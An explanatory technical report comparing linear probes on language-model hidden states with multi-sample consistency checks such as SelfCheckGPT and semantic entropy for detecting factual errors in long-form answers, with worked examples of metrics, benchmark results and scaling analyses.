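# Linear probes for factuality in long-form generation, and their cost compared with multi-sample checks

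## What a factuality detector for long answers has to do

The text a large language model writes can be fluent but wrong. When a model presents a false or unsupported statement about the world as fact, researchers call the statement a hallucination. A factuality detector is a separate program, usually far smaller than the model, that estimates how likely each statement is to be true. Early detectors mostly checked short answers, which contain a single statement to check. Long-form generation produces answers of one or more paragraphs, which are harder to check because they make many separate factual statements, some true and some false. This report compares two kinds of detector. A linear probe is a small classifier that takes as input the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. A multi-sample check generates several answers to the same question and tests whether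 they agree.

*Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation* (Han, Band and colleagues, 2025) includes part of a model-written biography of the linguist Alexander Vovin. According to the biography, he works on teaching materials for the Ainu language, joins projects to preserve and promote Ainu culture, holds a professorship in Japanese and Korean at the University of California, Davis, won a Japan Foundation prize in 2009, and is a fellow of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The paper marks four of these nine claims as true, including the prize and its date, and five as false, including the professorship, the university and the fellowship.

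A single score for this passage would be 4/9, or 44%, which doesn't help a reader who wants to know whether Vovin taught at Davis. Keeping or discarding the whole answer would treat the correct statement about the prize the same as the false one about the job. Scoring each sentence is better but still too coarse. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) found that 40% of ChatGPT's sentences in such biographies mixed supported and unsupported information. A model's average accuracy is also a poor guide to any one statement, because errors are not spread evenly. Accuracy fell towards the end of a biography, and ChatGPT's dropped from 80% for the most frequently mentioned people to 16% for the least.

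### From an answer to labelled claims

The usual remedy is to split the answer into atomic claims, which are short, self-contained factual statements. (Min and colleagues call them atomic facts.) A language model does the first split. In the *FActScore* data, human annotators then revised the result, splitting claims further in 18% of cases and merging them in 34%. One sentence about the performer Ylona Garcia, which names three television programmes, becomes eight claims, including that she appeared in *ASAP*, that *ASAP* is a TV show, and that she appeared in *Wansapanataym Presents: Annika PINTAsera*.

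An annotator with fact-checking experience searches English Wikipedia for that last claim and may not use other sources or prior knowledge. The claim is labeled Not-supported, which covers both claims that Wikipedia contradicts and claims on which it has no information. The next claim, that *Annika PINTAsera* is a TV show, is labeled Irrelevant because it only elaborates on an appearance that has no support. In total, the sentence has four Supported claims, two Not-supported and two Irrelevant.

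FActScore, the measure, is the supported share of all the claims in an answer:

f(y) = (number of claims in answer y that the knowledge source supports) / (number of claims in y)

Irrelevant claims stay in the denominator, so the Garcia sentence scores 4/8. Min and colleagues prompted three systems for biographies of 183 people and averaged the scores, leaving out refusals. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which had a search engine, 71.5%. Those systems are long out of date, but later detector studies still use the biographies and the labelling procedure.

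Hand labelling is slow, so Min and colleagues also automated it. Their program retrieves five passages from the person's Wikipedia page, gives them to a language model with the claim and the question "True or False?", and uses the model's answer as the label. The best versions came within 2 percentage points of the human score for each system, but those scores are averages, in which wrong labels in opposite directions cancel out. Researchers train and grade probes on individual labels, so accuracy on individual claims matters more here. With ChatGPT as the judge, the F1 score for finding unsupported claims (which combines the share of flags that are right with the share of unsupported claims found) was 87.5 out of 100 on InstructGPT's biographies, 80.2 on ChatGPT's and 65.8 on PerplexityAI's.

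Labels based on Wikipedia also mark some true statements as false, because Wikipedia leaves facts out. Min and colleagues took 30 ChatGPT claims about little-known people that Wikipedia did not support and searched the rest of the web for them. They found support for three, including one about a memoir that is listed on Google Books but not on Wikipedia. A perfect detector would be scored as wrong for calling such claims true.

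Wei and colleagues widened the range of subjects in 2024 with LongFact, a set of 2,280 prompts that ask for detailed factual answers. They released it with a checker called SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator). As *HalluLens* (2025) describes it, SAFE also splits an answer into individual facts, but it checks them through Google Search, with GPT-3.5-Turbo as the language model. Its summary score, F1@K, also counts recall, measured against K, the number of facts people would want in an answer. FActScore ignores recall, so a model can do well on it by writing very little.

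*FactAlign* (2024) gives partial evidence of how much the choice of source changes the labels. It replaced Google with a Wikipedia search to save money. Its counts of supported facts correlated at 0.93 with SAFE's, and its counts of unsupported facts at 0.82. These are correlations between totals, so agreement on single claims could be lower. The correlation is also weaker for unsupported facts, the errors a detector is meant to find.

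None of this can run on every answer a model gives. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* that one sentence may produce tens of claims, each needing several searches and several calls to a language model. Min and colleagues counted 26 to 41 claims in an average biography, so even two searches per claim would mean 52 to 82 searches before the reader got a result. Human checking cost them about $4 per biography. A research group can do this once to build a dataset, but everyday use needs a signal that requires no outside source. The two candidates are agreement among several sampled answers, for which SelfCheckGPT is the best-known method, and the model's hidden states.

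### From a hidden state to a probability

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most current language models are transformers, which pass each token through a stack of layers. At each layer, the token has a hidden state, which is a vector of numbers. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) studied the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state. A 20-token claim therefore produces 640 hidden states in that model, and a probe typically reads one of them.

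A linear probe turns a hidden state h into a probability p:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here w is a list of weights, one for each entry of h, and b is a number that shifts the result up or down. The product w·h is the sum of each entry of h times its weight. Suppose hidden states had three entries instead of 4,096, with w = (1.0, 2.0, 0.5) and b = −0.1. A claim with h = (0.8, −0.5, 1.2) gives 0.8 − 1.0 + 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.3, and sigmoid(0.3) is about 0.57. If the middle entry were +0.5 instead, the sum would be 2.3 and the probability about 0.91. The middle entry has the largest weight, so changing it moves the sum more than an equal change to either of the others.

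Training finds the w and b that give high probabilities to claims labelled true and low probabilities to claims labelled false. For a 4,096-entry hidden state, this means learning 4,097 numbers, and the language model is left unchanged. In Han and colleagues' probes, p is the probability that a claim is true. Obeso and colleagues use the same formula but reverse the labels, so their p is the probability that a token belongs to a made-up name, date or similar item.

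Azaria and Mitchell argued that a model's internal state should differ between true and false sentences because the difference helps it predict what comes next. After "The sun orbits the Earth", a model is more likely to continue with a correction, while after the true version it is more likely to go on to the other planets. They assembled 6,084 short true or false sentences on six topics, such as "Oranjestad is a city in Aruba", then trained a small neural network as a classifier on five topics and tested it on the sixth. Average accuracy was 71% for OPT-6.7B and 83% for Llama 2, where guessing would give about 50%. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, studied linear probes instead, partly because other researchers had shown that the earlier classifier failed on sentences containing "not". In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 models, probes trained only on number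 comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" classified statements about Spanish vocabulary with over 95% accuracy. They also changed the hidden states along a probe's direction. In the 13-billion model, the best such change moved the model's true-or-false output for false statements 85% of the way to its output for true ones, so the direction affected the output rather than merely correlating with truth.

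*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) later reproduced the effect in a one-layer toy transformer. When trained on text where true statements tended to appear alongside other true ones, and false alongside false, the model first memorised individual facts and later learned to separate true from false along a line, which improved its predictions. The experiment tests much the same argument as the one about the sun.

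All of this early probing work used short statements, presented one at a time. Marks and Tegmark chose simple, uncontroversial ones that the models very probably knew enough to judge, and they note that they cannot separate "true" from "commonly believed" on such data. But when a model writes a biography of an obscure linguist, it may never have learned the facts, and each claim follows others in the same paragraph, some of them wrong.

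### How to grade a detector

Han and colleagues' probe gave the claim about Vovin's fellowship, which is labelled false, a 0.4838 probability of being true. The detector catches this error with a cut-off of 0.5 but misses it with a cut-off of 0.45, so any single accuracy figure depends partly on the choice of cut-off.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, often just AUC) avoids the choice. It is the chance that the detector scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Let false claims be the positives, and let the score be suspicion, one minus the probability of truth. Imagine 15 claims:

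| Claims | Suspicion scores |
|---|---|
| 5 false | 0.95, 0.80, 0.60, 0.40, 0.15 |
| 10 true | 0.70, 0.50, 0.35, 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.12, 0.10, 0.08, 0.05 |

There are 50 ways to pair a false claim with a true one. The false claim has the higher score in 41 of them, so the AUROC is 0.82. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1.0.

People who deploy a detector still have to pick a cut-off, and they usually care about false alarms. Recall at a 10% false-positive rate is the share of false claims that the detector catches when it wrongly flags one true claim in ten. In the table, a cut-off between 0.50 and 0.60 gives that rate. The detector then wrongly flags one true claim (0.70) and catches three of the five false ones, for a recall of 60%.

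The share of hallucinated items caught at a given false-positive rate can differ a good deal between detectors with the same AUROC. Obeso and colleagues tested two comparison methods on Llama-3.3-70B that both had an AUROC of 0.71, but at a 10% false-positive rate one caught 30% of the hallucinated items and the other 39%. Their linear probe reached 0.87 and caught 65%, but still missed about a third. ChatGPT's average biography in the *FActScore* data had about 20 supported claims, so at a 10% false-positive rate a reader would see roughly two false alarms per biography.

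Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of false claims a detector flags and the share of true claims it passes. At a cut-off of 0.45, the example detector flags three of five false claims (60%) and passes eight of ten true ones (80%), so its balanced accuracy is 70%. Averaging the two shares matters when one kind of claim is more common. A detector that never flagged anything would have an ordinary accuracy of 67% on these 15 claims, but a balanced accuracy of only 50%.

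Calibration is separate from ranking. A detector is calibrated if its probabilities match how often claims are true, so about eight of every ten claims it scores at 0.8 should be true. Halving all the probabilities doesn't change the AUROC, because the order stays the same, but a reader who took a score of 0.4 at face value would then distrust claims that are mostly true. Han and colleagues call their probes well calibrated because discarding the lowest-scoring claims raises the accuracy of the rest. That result depends only on the order of the scores, so it shows that the ranking is useful, but a probe with badly wrong probabilities could achieve it too.

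## SelfCheckGPT and other checks that compare several samples

A language model usually picks each token partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently each time. Multi-sample checks use these differences to look for invented details. A fact the model learned well in training should appear in most of its answers, while an invented detail should change from one answer to the next. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) illustrates this with the unfinished sentence "Lionel Messi is a". Messi is famous, so a model will probably give "footballer" a high probability. After "John Smith is a", many professions are about equally likely, so the one the model picks will often be wrong.

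A checker could estimate this uncertainty from the model's token probabilities, but ChatGPT's users couldn't see those in 2023. SelfCheckGPT therefore uses only the text of the answers. It doesn't need a database and, unlike a probe, it doesn't need labelled examples or access to hidden states.

### How SelfCheckGPT scores a sentence

The model first writes the answer the user will read, with its temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses tokens, set to 0. It then answers the same prompt N more times at a temperature of 1.0. Manakul and colleagues used N = 20 in their main experiments.

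The checker compares each sentence of the main answer with each of the 20 samples. In the most accurate version, it gives a language model one sample and one sentence and asks whether the sample supports the sentence. A yes counts as 0 and a no as 1. About 2% of GPT-3's replies were neither, and these count as 0.5. The sentence's inconsistency score is the average:

S = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_N) / N

Here xₙ is the result of the comparison with sample n. For example, the biography of Alexander Vovin falsely claims that he is a professor at Davis. If 3 of the 20 samples supported this claim, 16 didn't, and one reply was unusable, the score would be (3 × 0 + 16 × 1 + 1 × 0.5) / 20 = 0.825, which would mark the sentence as suspect. If 17 samples supported the claim and 3 didn't, the score would be 0.15.

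A sample that leaves out a fact also counts as not supporting it. A true detail that the model rarely mentions, such as the year of a minor prize, can therefore score as badly as an invented one.

Manakul and colleagues tried four other ways to make the comparison. One uses BERTScore, which measures how similar two sentences are from a neural network's representations of their words. This variant finds the sentence in each sample that is most similar to the one being checked, averages the 20 similarities and subtracts the average from 1. The question-answering variant turns the sentence being checked into multiple-choice questions. A second program answers each question using the main answer and then using each sample, and the score rises with the share of samples that lead to a different choice.

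The much simpler n-gram variant counts how often each word or short run of words occurs in the samples and the main answer together. The best version counts single tokens and scores each sentence by its rarest one, so a sentence looks suspicious if it names a university that appears in none of the samples.

The last variant uses natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one text entails another, contradicts it or does neither. A small NLI model gives a raw score for entailment, z_e, and one for contradiction, z_c. The checker ignores the neutral option and computes

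P(contradiction) = e^(z_c) / (e^(z_e) + e^(z_c))

for each sample, then takes the average.

### The WikiBio experiment

No standard dataset existed for this task, so Manakul and colleagues built one. They picked 238 subjects from WikiBio, a collection of Wikipedia biographies, using only the longest fifth of the articles to avoid very obscure people. GPT-3 (text-davinci-003) wrote a passage on each. Annotators labelled 39.9% of the 1,908 sentences as having major inaccuracies, 33.1% as having minor ones, and 27.0% as accurate.

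The main measure was the area under the precision–recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged sentences that were flagged correctly, and the area is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall. Random guessing would score about the same as the share of positives, which is 73 out of 100 when the task is to find inaccurate sentences. The last column below gives the correlation, multiplied by 100, between a passage's average score and its human rating.

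| Method | Finding inaccurate sentences | Finding accurate sentences | Correlation over passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 73.0 | 27.0 | – |
| GPT-3's own token probabilities (average) | 83.2 | 54.0 | 57.0 |
| SelfCheckGPT, BERTScore | 82.0 | 44.2 | 58.2 |
| SelfCheckGPT, question answering | 84.3 | 48.1 | 61.1 |
| SelfCheckGPT, single-token counts | 85.6 | 58.5 | 64.7 |
| SelfCheckGPT, NLI | 92.5 | 66.1 | 74.1 |
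| SelfCheckGPT, prompting | 93.4 | 67.1 | 78.3 |

The 93.4 is less impressive given that guessing scores 73. On a harder task, finding major inaccuracies in passages that GPT-3 had not entirely made up, prompting scored 53.2 against 29.7 for guessing. Still, prompting beat GPT-3's own token probabilities on every measure, using only text. NLI came close and needs less computation, because prompting calls a large language model for every pair of sentence and sample. Most of the benefit came from the first few samples. With four samples instead of 20, the correlation for prompting fell only from 78.3 to 76.5.

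GPT-3 made errors in almost three quarters of its sentences, so these figures are now mostly of historical interest. The method also scores whole sentences rather than atomic claims, which Manakul and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

### Questions about each claim, and graphs of claims

Single claims are hard to score by comparing samples, since two samples can differ either because the model is uncertain about the facts or only because they cover different facts. For example, one biography may describe a woman's family where another describes her job, which is not evidence that either is wrong.

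Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, get round this by asking about each claim directly. A language model splits the long answer into claims and writes questions to which each claim could be the answer. The model that wrote the original answer then answers each question three more times. Next, the program groups these answers and the original claim by meaning. Two answers go in the same group if each entails the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one. The semantic entropy is

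H = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

where p(c) is the share of answers in group c. Four answers with the same meaning give 0. A three-to-one split gives 0.56, and four different meanings give 1.39. The claim's final score is the average over its questions, and a high score suggests an error.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this on GPT-4's biographies of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little else about them online. On this small set of 150 hand-labelled claims, semantic entropy had a higher AUROC than two methods that ask the model to judge the claim directly. They also ran a much larger test on short, sentence-length answers, with 30 combinations of models and tasks. In this early comparison, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, against 0.687 for a logistic regression on the model's final hidden state, which is in effect a linear probe.

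Grouping by meaning can also fail. When Llama 2 gave the launch date of BSkyB's digital service as "1998" in one answer and "1 October 1998" in two others, the program put the two forms of the date in different groups and flagged a correct answer.

Jiang, Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *Graph-based Uncertainty Metrics for Long-form Language Model Outputs*, returned to whole sampled answers but used more of the information in them. A language model extracts the claims from several samples and merges duplicates into one list. The program then draws a graph with a point for each claim and each sample, and a line wherever a sample entails a claim. Counting a claim's lines gives the same ranking as SelfCheckGPT's average, except that it ranks claims instead of sentences. Jiang and colleagues tried several measures of how central a point is. Closeness, which is based on the number of steps from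 a claim to every other point, worked best.

For example, three sampled biographies of a chemist might all include the claim that she is a chemist, while only the first two say she studied in Leeds, only the first mentions a prize, and only the third mentions a job in Rome. Simple counting gives the prize and the job the same score, one out of three. Closeness separates them by using a graph that links each claim to the biographies containing it. The shortest paths from the prize to the other six points (three biographies and three claims) add up to 15 steps, and those from the job add up to 17. Closeness is the smallest possible total, here 9, divided by the actual total, so its maximum is 1. The prize scores 0.60 and the job 0.53, because the biography that mentions the prize shares more claims with the others.

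Closeness improved the area under the precision–recall curve by an average of 6.8% over earlier methods on biographies and a second set of factual prompts. Jiang and colleagues also used the scores to rewrite answers. They kept the most reliable claims from all the samples and had a language model combine them. At a cut-off where 95% of the claims were true, the rewritten answers contained 70% more true claims than those of competing methods.

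### Where sampling methods stood in 2026

*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) compares these approaches on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick. The prompts asked for 500 biographies from the *FActScore* data and for facts about 400 chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. Each model wrote a main answer and ten samples, and a language model labelled the claims by checking them against Wikipedia.

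The simplest method they tested, claim-response entailment, is close to SelfCheckGPT's NLI variant. It scores claims instead of sentences, and it averages the probability that each sample entails the claim:

confidence = (1/m) × Σ P(sample j entails the claim), for m samples

The table gives the range of AUROC over the five models, taking the best version of each method for each model.

| Method | Biographies | Science and geography |
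|---|---|---|
| Claim-response entailment | 0.72–0.79 | 0.67–0.72 |
| Graph-based | 0.73–0.80 | 0.66–0.72 |
| Questions about each claim | 0.62–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |
| Best sentence-level method | 0.65–0.72 | 0.57–0.67 |

Graph-based scores led in most of the ten combinations of model and dataset, but always by less than 0.01. Part of that lead may come from picking the best of five graph measures after seeing the results. Claim-response entailment had the higher area under the precision–recall curve in all ten. Bouchard and colleagues recommend it as the default because it doesn't require splitting and merging the claims of every sample. They found almost no gain from using more than five samples.

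The entailment score also beat a version that, like SelfCheckGPT, ignores the neutral option. A likely reason is that many samples don't mention a given claim. The entailment score counts this omission against the claim, whereas under the SelfCheckGPT formula it has to be classified as either support or contradiction.

Asking questions about each claim worked badly, worse even than asking a model to state its confidence. Bouchard and colleagues explain why with the claim "Katherine Ryan was an actor". The question "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?" has several correct answers, because she is also a comedian, writer, presenter and singer. The model can give a different correct answer each time, and the method counts this variation as uncertainty. The question "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" avoids the problem but gives the answer away. Farquhar and colleagues got better results, possibly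 because they used larger units that often contained several atomic claims. Semantic entropy therefore seems to work poorly with very small claims, rather than in general.

A method with an AUROC of 0.8 misses many errors but is still useful for filtering claims. Removing the lower-scoring half of the claims raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies from 72% to about 90%, though it also made them much shorter. Most of the claim-level methods were poorly calibrated. The study also left out every method that reads hidden states, so it compares the sampling methods only with each other.

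Bhardwaj, Kempe and Rudner (2026), in *Embedding Trust*, take a cheaper route that never splits the answers into claims. An embedding model turns each whole answer into a vector, and answers with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The method puts the cosine similarity of every pair into an N × N table, divides the table by N and computes its eigenvalues λ, which measure how far the vectors spread over independent directions. The score, which they call semantic isotropy, is

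I = −Σ λ ln λ / ln N

The score is 0 if all the vectors point the same way and 1 if they are all at right angles to each other. For two answers with a cosine similarity of 0.9, the eigenvalues are 0.95 and 0.05 and the score is 0.29. At a similarity of 0.5, the score is 0.81.

Semantic isotropy was tested on answers of about 500 words from Llama 3.1 8B, Phi 3.5 Mini and GPT-4.1 Mini. The subjects came from trivia questions, the *FActScore* biographies and book summaries. Only Llama and Phi wrote the book summaries. Semantic isotropy predicted the average accuracy of a model's answers on a subject better than SelfCheckGPT's NLI variant, semantic entropy and a form of claim-response entailment called LUQ-Atomic. It was also about 170 times faster than LUQ-Atomic, excluding the time to generate the samples. Its AUROC for detecting whether more than half of the content was true reached about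 0.95 on Phi's book summaries and 0.90 on Llama's biographies.

Those figures aren't comparable with the 0.8 for single claims, because semantic isotropy gives one score for the whole set of answers to a prompt and can't be used to identify which claims are wrong. Bhardwaj and colleagues propose using it as a first pass to decide which answers need checking claim by claim.

### Errors that every sample repeats

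All these methods depend on errors varying from sample to sample. Suppose a model's training text repeated a misconception so often that the model states it every time. Then all 20 samples support the false sentence, so its SelfCheckGPT score and semantic entropy are both 0, as they would be for a well-known fact. Drawing more samples doesn't help, because they repeat the misconception too.

Comparing samples can miss errors that a model repeats consistently, as the methods' inventors acknowledge. Farquhar and colleagues claim to detect only confabulations, which they define as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes gives the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one. They argue that confabulations make up a large share of errors, because semantic entropy outperformed the hidden-state classifier even though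 the classifier could in principle detect other kinds too. This evidence is indirect, since the classifier may have done worse for other reasons, such as its training data. Bhardwaj and colleagues call their score uninformative for errors that stay the same across samples. They also found it weaker on GPT-4.1 Mini's trivia answers, which kept a uniform style even when they were wrong.

In one of the original SelfCheckGPT experiments, Manakul and colleagues replaced the 20 samples with the first paragraph of the real Wikipedia article and ran the same prompting check. The correlation with human ratings of passages rose from 78.3 to 85.9, and the score on the harder sentence task rose from 53.2 to 65.3. These gains suggest how much sampling misses. Part of the gap may come from errors that the model repeated across samples, and part may come from true statements that few samples happened to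 include.

Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, measured confident errors more directly, using short trivia and search-engine questions. They asked base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each question six times, and kept the questions that a model got right every time. When they put those questions in differently worded but harmless prompts, the base models got 3% to 14% of them wrong. Llama, for example, had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but answered the Arctic fox after an instruction to be truthful and meticulously accurate.

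The researchers then checked how many of these errors a model made with high certainty, using three measures: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between that probability and the next most likely token's, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the cut-off that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 9% and 43% of the errors counted as high-certainty, depending on the model, the questions and the measure. With semantic entropy, the measure closest to a multi-sample check, the share was 11% for the base Mistral model on trivia and 31% for its instruction-tuned version on the search-engine questions.

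These percentages don't carry over directly to long answers. Simhi and colleagues chose prompts that would bring out errors, and they counted only questions that the model could otherwise answer, which mostly excluded misconceptions that the model had learned and would repeat under any prompt. The share of consistent errors in an ordinary biography could therefore be higher or lower. The experiment does establish that confident errors are not rare accidents. They also recurred across prompt wordings more often than errors in general. For Llama on the search-engine questions, the confident errors under different wordings overlapped by 16%, compared with 5% for random sets of errors of the same size.

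Simhi and colleagues compared how often different methods caught the confident errors, so that the system could decline to answer. Prompts that told the model to reflect on its answer did worst, and methods based on sampling or entropy did better. A linear probe on the hidden state of the last token did better still, and caught confident errors almost as well as errors in general. Training the probe on extra examples of confident errors improved it a little, but it still missed some.

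This comparison is somewhat unfair to the sampling methods. The researchers picked the test cases because certainty measures rated them as certain, so other methods that rely on certainty were likely to fail on them. The probe was also trained on labelled answers to the same kinds of question. Even so, its success means the hidden states carried some information about errors that the certainty measures missed.

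## Claim probes on Llama models from 3B to 405B parameters

Simhi and colleagues tested their probe only on short answers, while Han and colleagues trained probes to score every claim in a long answer. They used four Llama 3 models, with 3, 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. The Llama models' test biographies averaged 58 to 71 claims each.

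### Scoring one claim

The generator first writes a single answer of up to 512 tokens. GPT-4o mini then splits it into atomic claims, rewrites each one to make sense on its own, drops irrelevant ones and records which part of the answer each claim came from. In a biography of Alexander Vovin, for example, "He is a fellow of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences" becomes "Alexander Vovin was a fellow of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences". The next step needs the name instead of the pronoun, but the rewrite also changed the tense, which would make a false claim about a former fellow true.

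The program then feeds the claim into a reader model, without the original question or the rest of the biography. The reader can be a smaller model, but in the main experiments it was the generator. It processes the claim's tokens once, without generating text, and the program copies the hidden state of one token, usually the last, at one layer. GPT-4o mini writes all the claims in a similar format, with punctuation at the end. Han and colleagues think this helps because the last token then plays the same role in every claim. If so, a probe might do worse on claims written in a different format.

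The probe turns the hidden state into a probability that the claim is true. For the claim about Vovin's fellowship, this was 0.4838, so the weighted sum inside the sigmoid must have been about −0.065, just below the zero that separates "probably false" from "probably true". The program then colours the matching words in the answer on a scale from red for low probabilities to green for high ones. If two claims share a word, the word takes the first claim's colour. The fellowship claim is false, but its score falls near the middle of the scale, so the colour would give the reader no clear warning.

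### Training the probe

The training claims came from the models' answers to LongFact prompts, and an automatic checker labelled them using web searches. Logistic regression, the standard way to fit a linear probe, then looks for the weights w that minimise

average loss over the claims + λ × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|)

where d is the number of entries in the hidden state. The loss is −ln p for a true claim and −ln(1 − p) for a false one. If the fellowship claim were a training example, its score of 0.4838 would give a loss of 0.66. A score of 0.1 would give only 0.11, and a score of 0.9 would give 2.30, so confident mistakes cost the most.

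The second term, called an L1 penalty, increases the loss as weights move away from zero, and λ sets how strongly. A weight stays nonzero only if it improves the predictions enough to offset its penalty, so many weights end up at exactly zero. The 8B probe needs a penalty of this kind because it has 4,096 weights to learn from only 3,374 claims. Without one, it could fit the training labels through chance patterns that don't occur in new claims.

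Han and colleagues also identified five informative entries in each of four models. One of them, in the 3B model, averaged 0.33 on supported claims and 0.21 on unsupported ones, but values within each group varied by about 0.2 either side of the average. Many false claims therefore had higher values than many true ones, so a probe has to combine several such weak signals. When the researchers fixed the chosen entries at values typical of supported claims while the models were writing, the share of true claims rose in all four models, including from 59.9% to 66.4% in the 8B model. This suggests that the entries affect what the model writes, but the test covered only ten people and didn't compare the effect with changing random entries.

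Han and colleagues' other classifier, XGBoost, is nonlinear. It sums the outputs of 1,000 small decision trees, each of which sorts claims using up to six successive yes-or-no tests on values in the hidden state. It can therefore learn that one value matters only when another is high, which a weighted sum can't express. This flexibility improved AUROC only marginally.

Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, reached a similar conclusion using three models of about 7 to 8 billion parameters. Their logistic regression, which penalises squared weights instead of absolute ones, matched or beat 12 more complicated designs. They traced most of the signal to the difference between the average hidden states of factual and hallucinated examples. A classifier using only this direction reached an AUROC of 0.834, and removing the direction reduced detection to chance level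 (0.499).

The full probes in that study averaged 0.952, far above any result in Han and colleagues' experiments. Probes on Llama 3.1 8B scored between 0.94 and 0.96 on Lee and colleagues' data, but 0.736 on biographies the model wrote. The difference in data probably explains much of the gap. Lee and colleagues used existing sets of factual and hallucinated responses, many of which the model might never have produced, whereas every false claim in the biographies was probable enough under the model to be generated.

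### Does a larger model make a better probe?

For the main test, each model wrote biographies of 30 people from the *FActScore* data, and a probe trained on that model's LongFact claims scored the biographies. The test labels came from Wikipedia, so both the subject matter and the source of the labels differed from those used in training.

| Model | Training claims | Training topics | Test claims | AUROC |
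|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1,531 | 25 | 1,867 | 0.726 ± 0.013 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3,374 | 50 | 1,732 | 0.736 ± 0.011 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4,204 | 75 | 2,028 | 0.745 ± 0.010 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4,469 | 40 | 2,138 | 0.758 ± 0.008 |

Han and colleagues describe the improvement as log-linear, meaning that AUROC rises by the same amount each time the model's size is multiplied by a given factor. The four scores lie close to such a line, which rises by about 0.014 for each tenfold increase in size. At that rate, a model with 4 trillion parameters would reach only about 0.77.

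Four points are few for establishing a law, and these have wide margins of error. Han and colleagues don't make clear whether their ± figures are standard errors or 95% intervals. They look like standard errors, because the usual formula gives 0.013 for a test like the 3B model's, which had 1,867 claims, about a third of them true. If so, the gap between the smallest and largest models is 0.032 with a standard error of 0.015, which is moderate evidence of an increase. The steps between neighbouring models are only about 0.01 and could be noise. A second table in the same paper gives the 8B model 0.741 instead of 0.736, a discrepancy half as large as one of those steps. The true uncertainty is probably larger than the formula suggests, because it treats claims as independent, and these come from only 30 biographies per model.

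The number of training claims also almost triples between the 3B and the 405B model, so some or all of the improvement could come from the extra labels.

Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, separated the two effects. They trained probes on 20 models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters, using anywhere from 32 to a million labels for each model. One of their tasks was to tell true statements, such as "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army", from copies with a wrong answer, here the Marine Corps. They measured error as 1 − AUROC. With a million labels, the error followed

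E(N) = A × N^(−α)

where N is the number of parameters in billions. For the Qwen2.5 models, A was 0.15 and α was 0.22, so doubling the size cut the error by about 14%. With D labels, the error was approximately

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) × B / (B + D√N)

with B = 3,400 for the same models. The error starts at 0.5, which is guessing, and falls towards E(N) as labels accumulate. Larger models get there sooner. The smallest Qwen2.5 model needed 8,200 labels to cover half the distance, and the largest needed 240.

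For a 3B model, this formula predicts an AUROC of about 0.67 with 1,531 labels and 0.77 with 4,469. That gain of 0.10 is three times the difference between Han and colleagues' smallest and largest models, but it is probably too high an estimate for their probes. The formula describes a larger probe that reads every token at every layer, and Wu and Wei found that a probe reading only the last token needs fewer labels to approach its best performance. Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Transfer*, also found only modest gains beyond 128 to 256 labels for simple probes trained on short answers. Still, even a third of the predicted gain would be enough to produce Han and colleagues' whole trend.

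Model size seems to matter when the number of labels is equal. In Wu and Wei's experiment, the AUROC for separating true from false statements rose from 0.82 for the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 0.94 for the largest, and error also fell with size in four other model families. A likely reason is that larger models have learned more facts. If a model has learned where Vovin worked, for example, a probe on it is better able to detect a false employer. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) measured factual recall in 16 models from 1B to 405B and found that it rose log-linearly with size, which accounted for 79% of the variation between models. Llama models did better than the overall trend, while Gemma and Qwen models did worse.

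In Han and colleagues' test, the error fell much more slowly, by less than 2% with each doubling in model size. One possible reason is that Wu and Wei's models all judged the same statements, while each Llama model judged its own. A larger model makes fewer errors, and those that remain may concern facts it doesn't know, which makes them harder to detect. In line with this, when Han and colleagues had all four Llama models read the same 1,386 claims by GPT-4o mini, AUROC rose more steeply with size, from 0.625 to 0.708. But on ChatGPT's older biographies, the 70B model's probe did worse than the 8B model's.

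### How the probes compared with sampling methods

Han and colleagues compared the probes with five other methods on the three larger Llama models and Gemma 2 9B. The sampling-based methods drew up to ten samples. The probes had higher AUROCs than semantic entropy, SelfCheckGPT and P(True), and roughly matched two graph-based methods while using up to 100 times fewer FLOPs.

In P(True), the generator judges whether its own claim is true after seeing alternative answers in the prompt. To produce these alternatives, GPT-4o mini writes questions to which the claim should be the answer, and the generator answers them several times.

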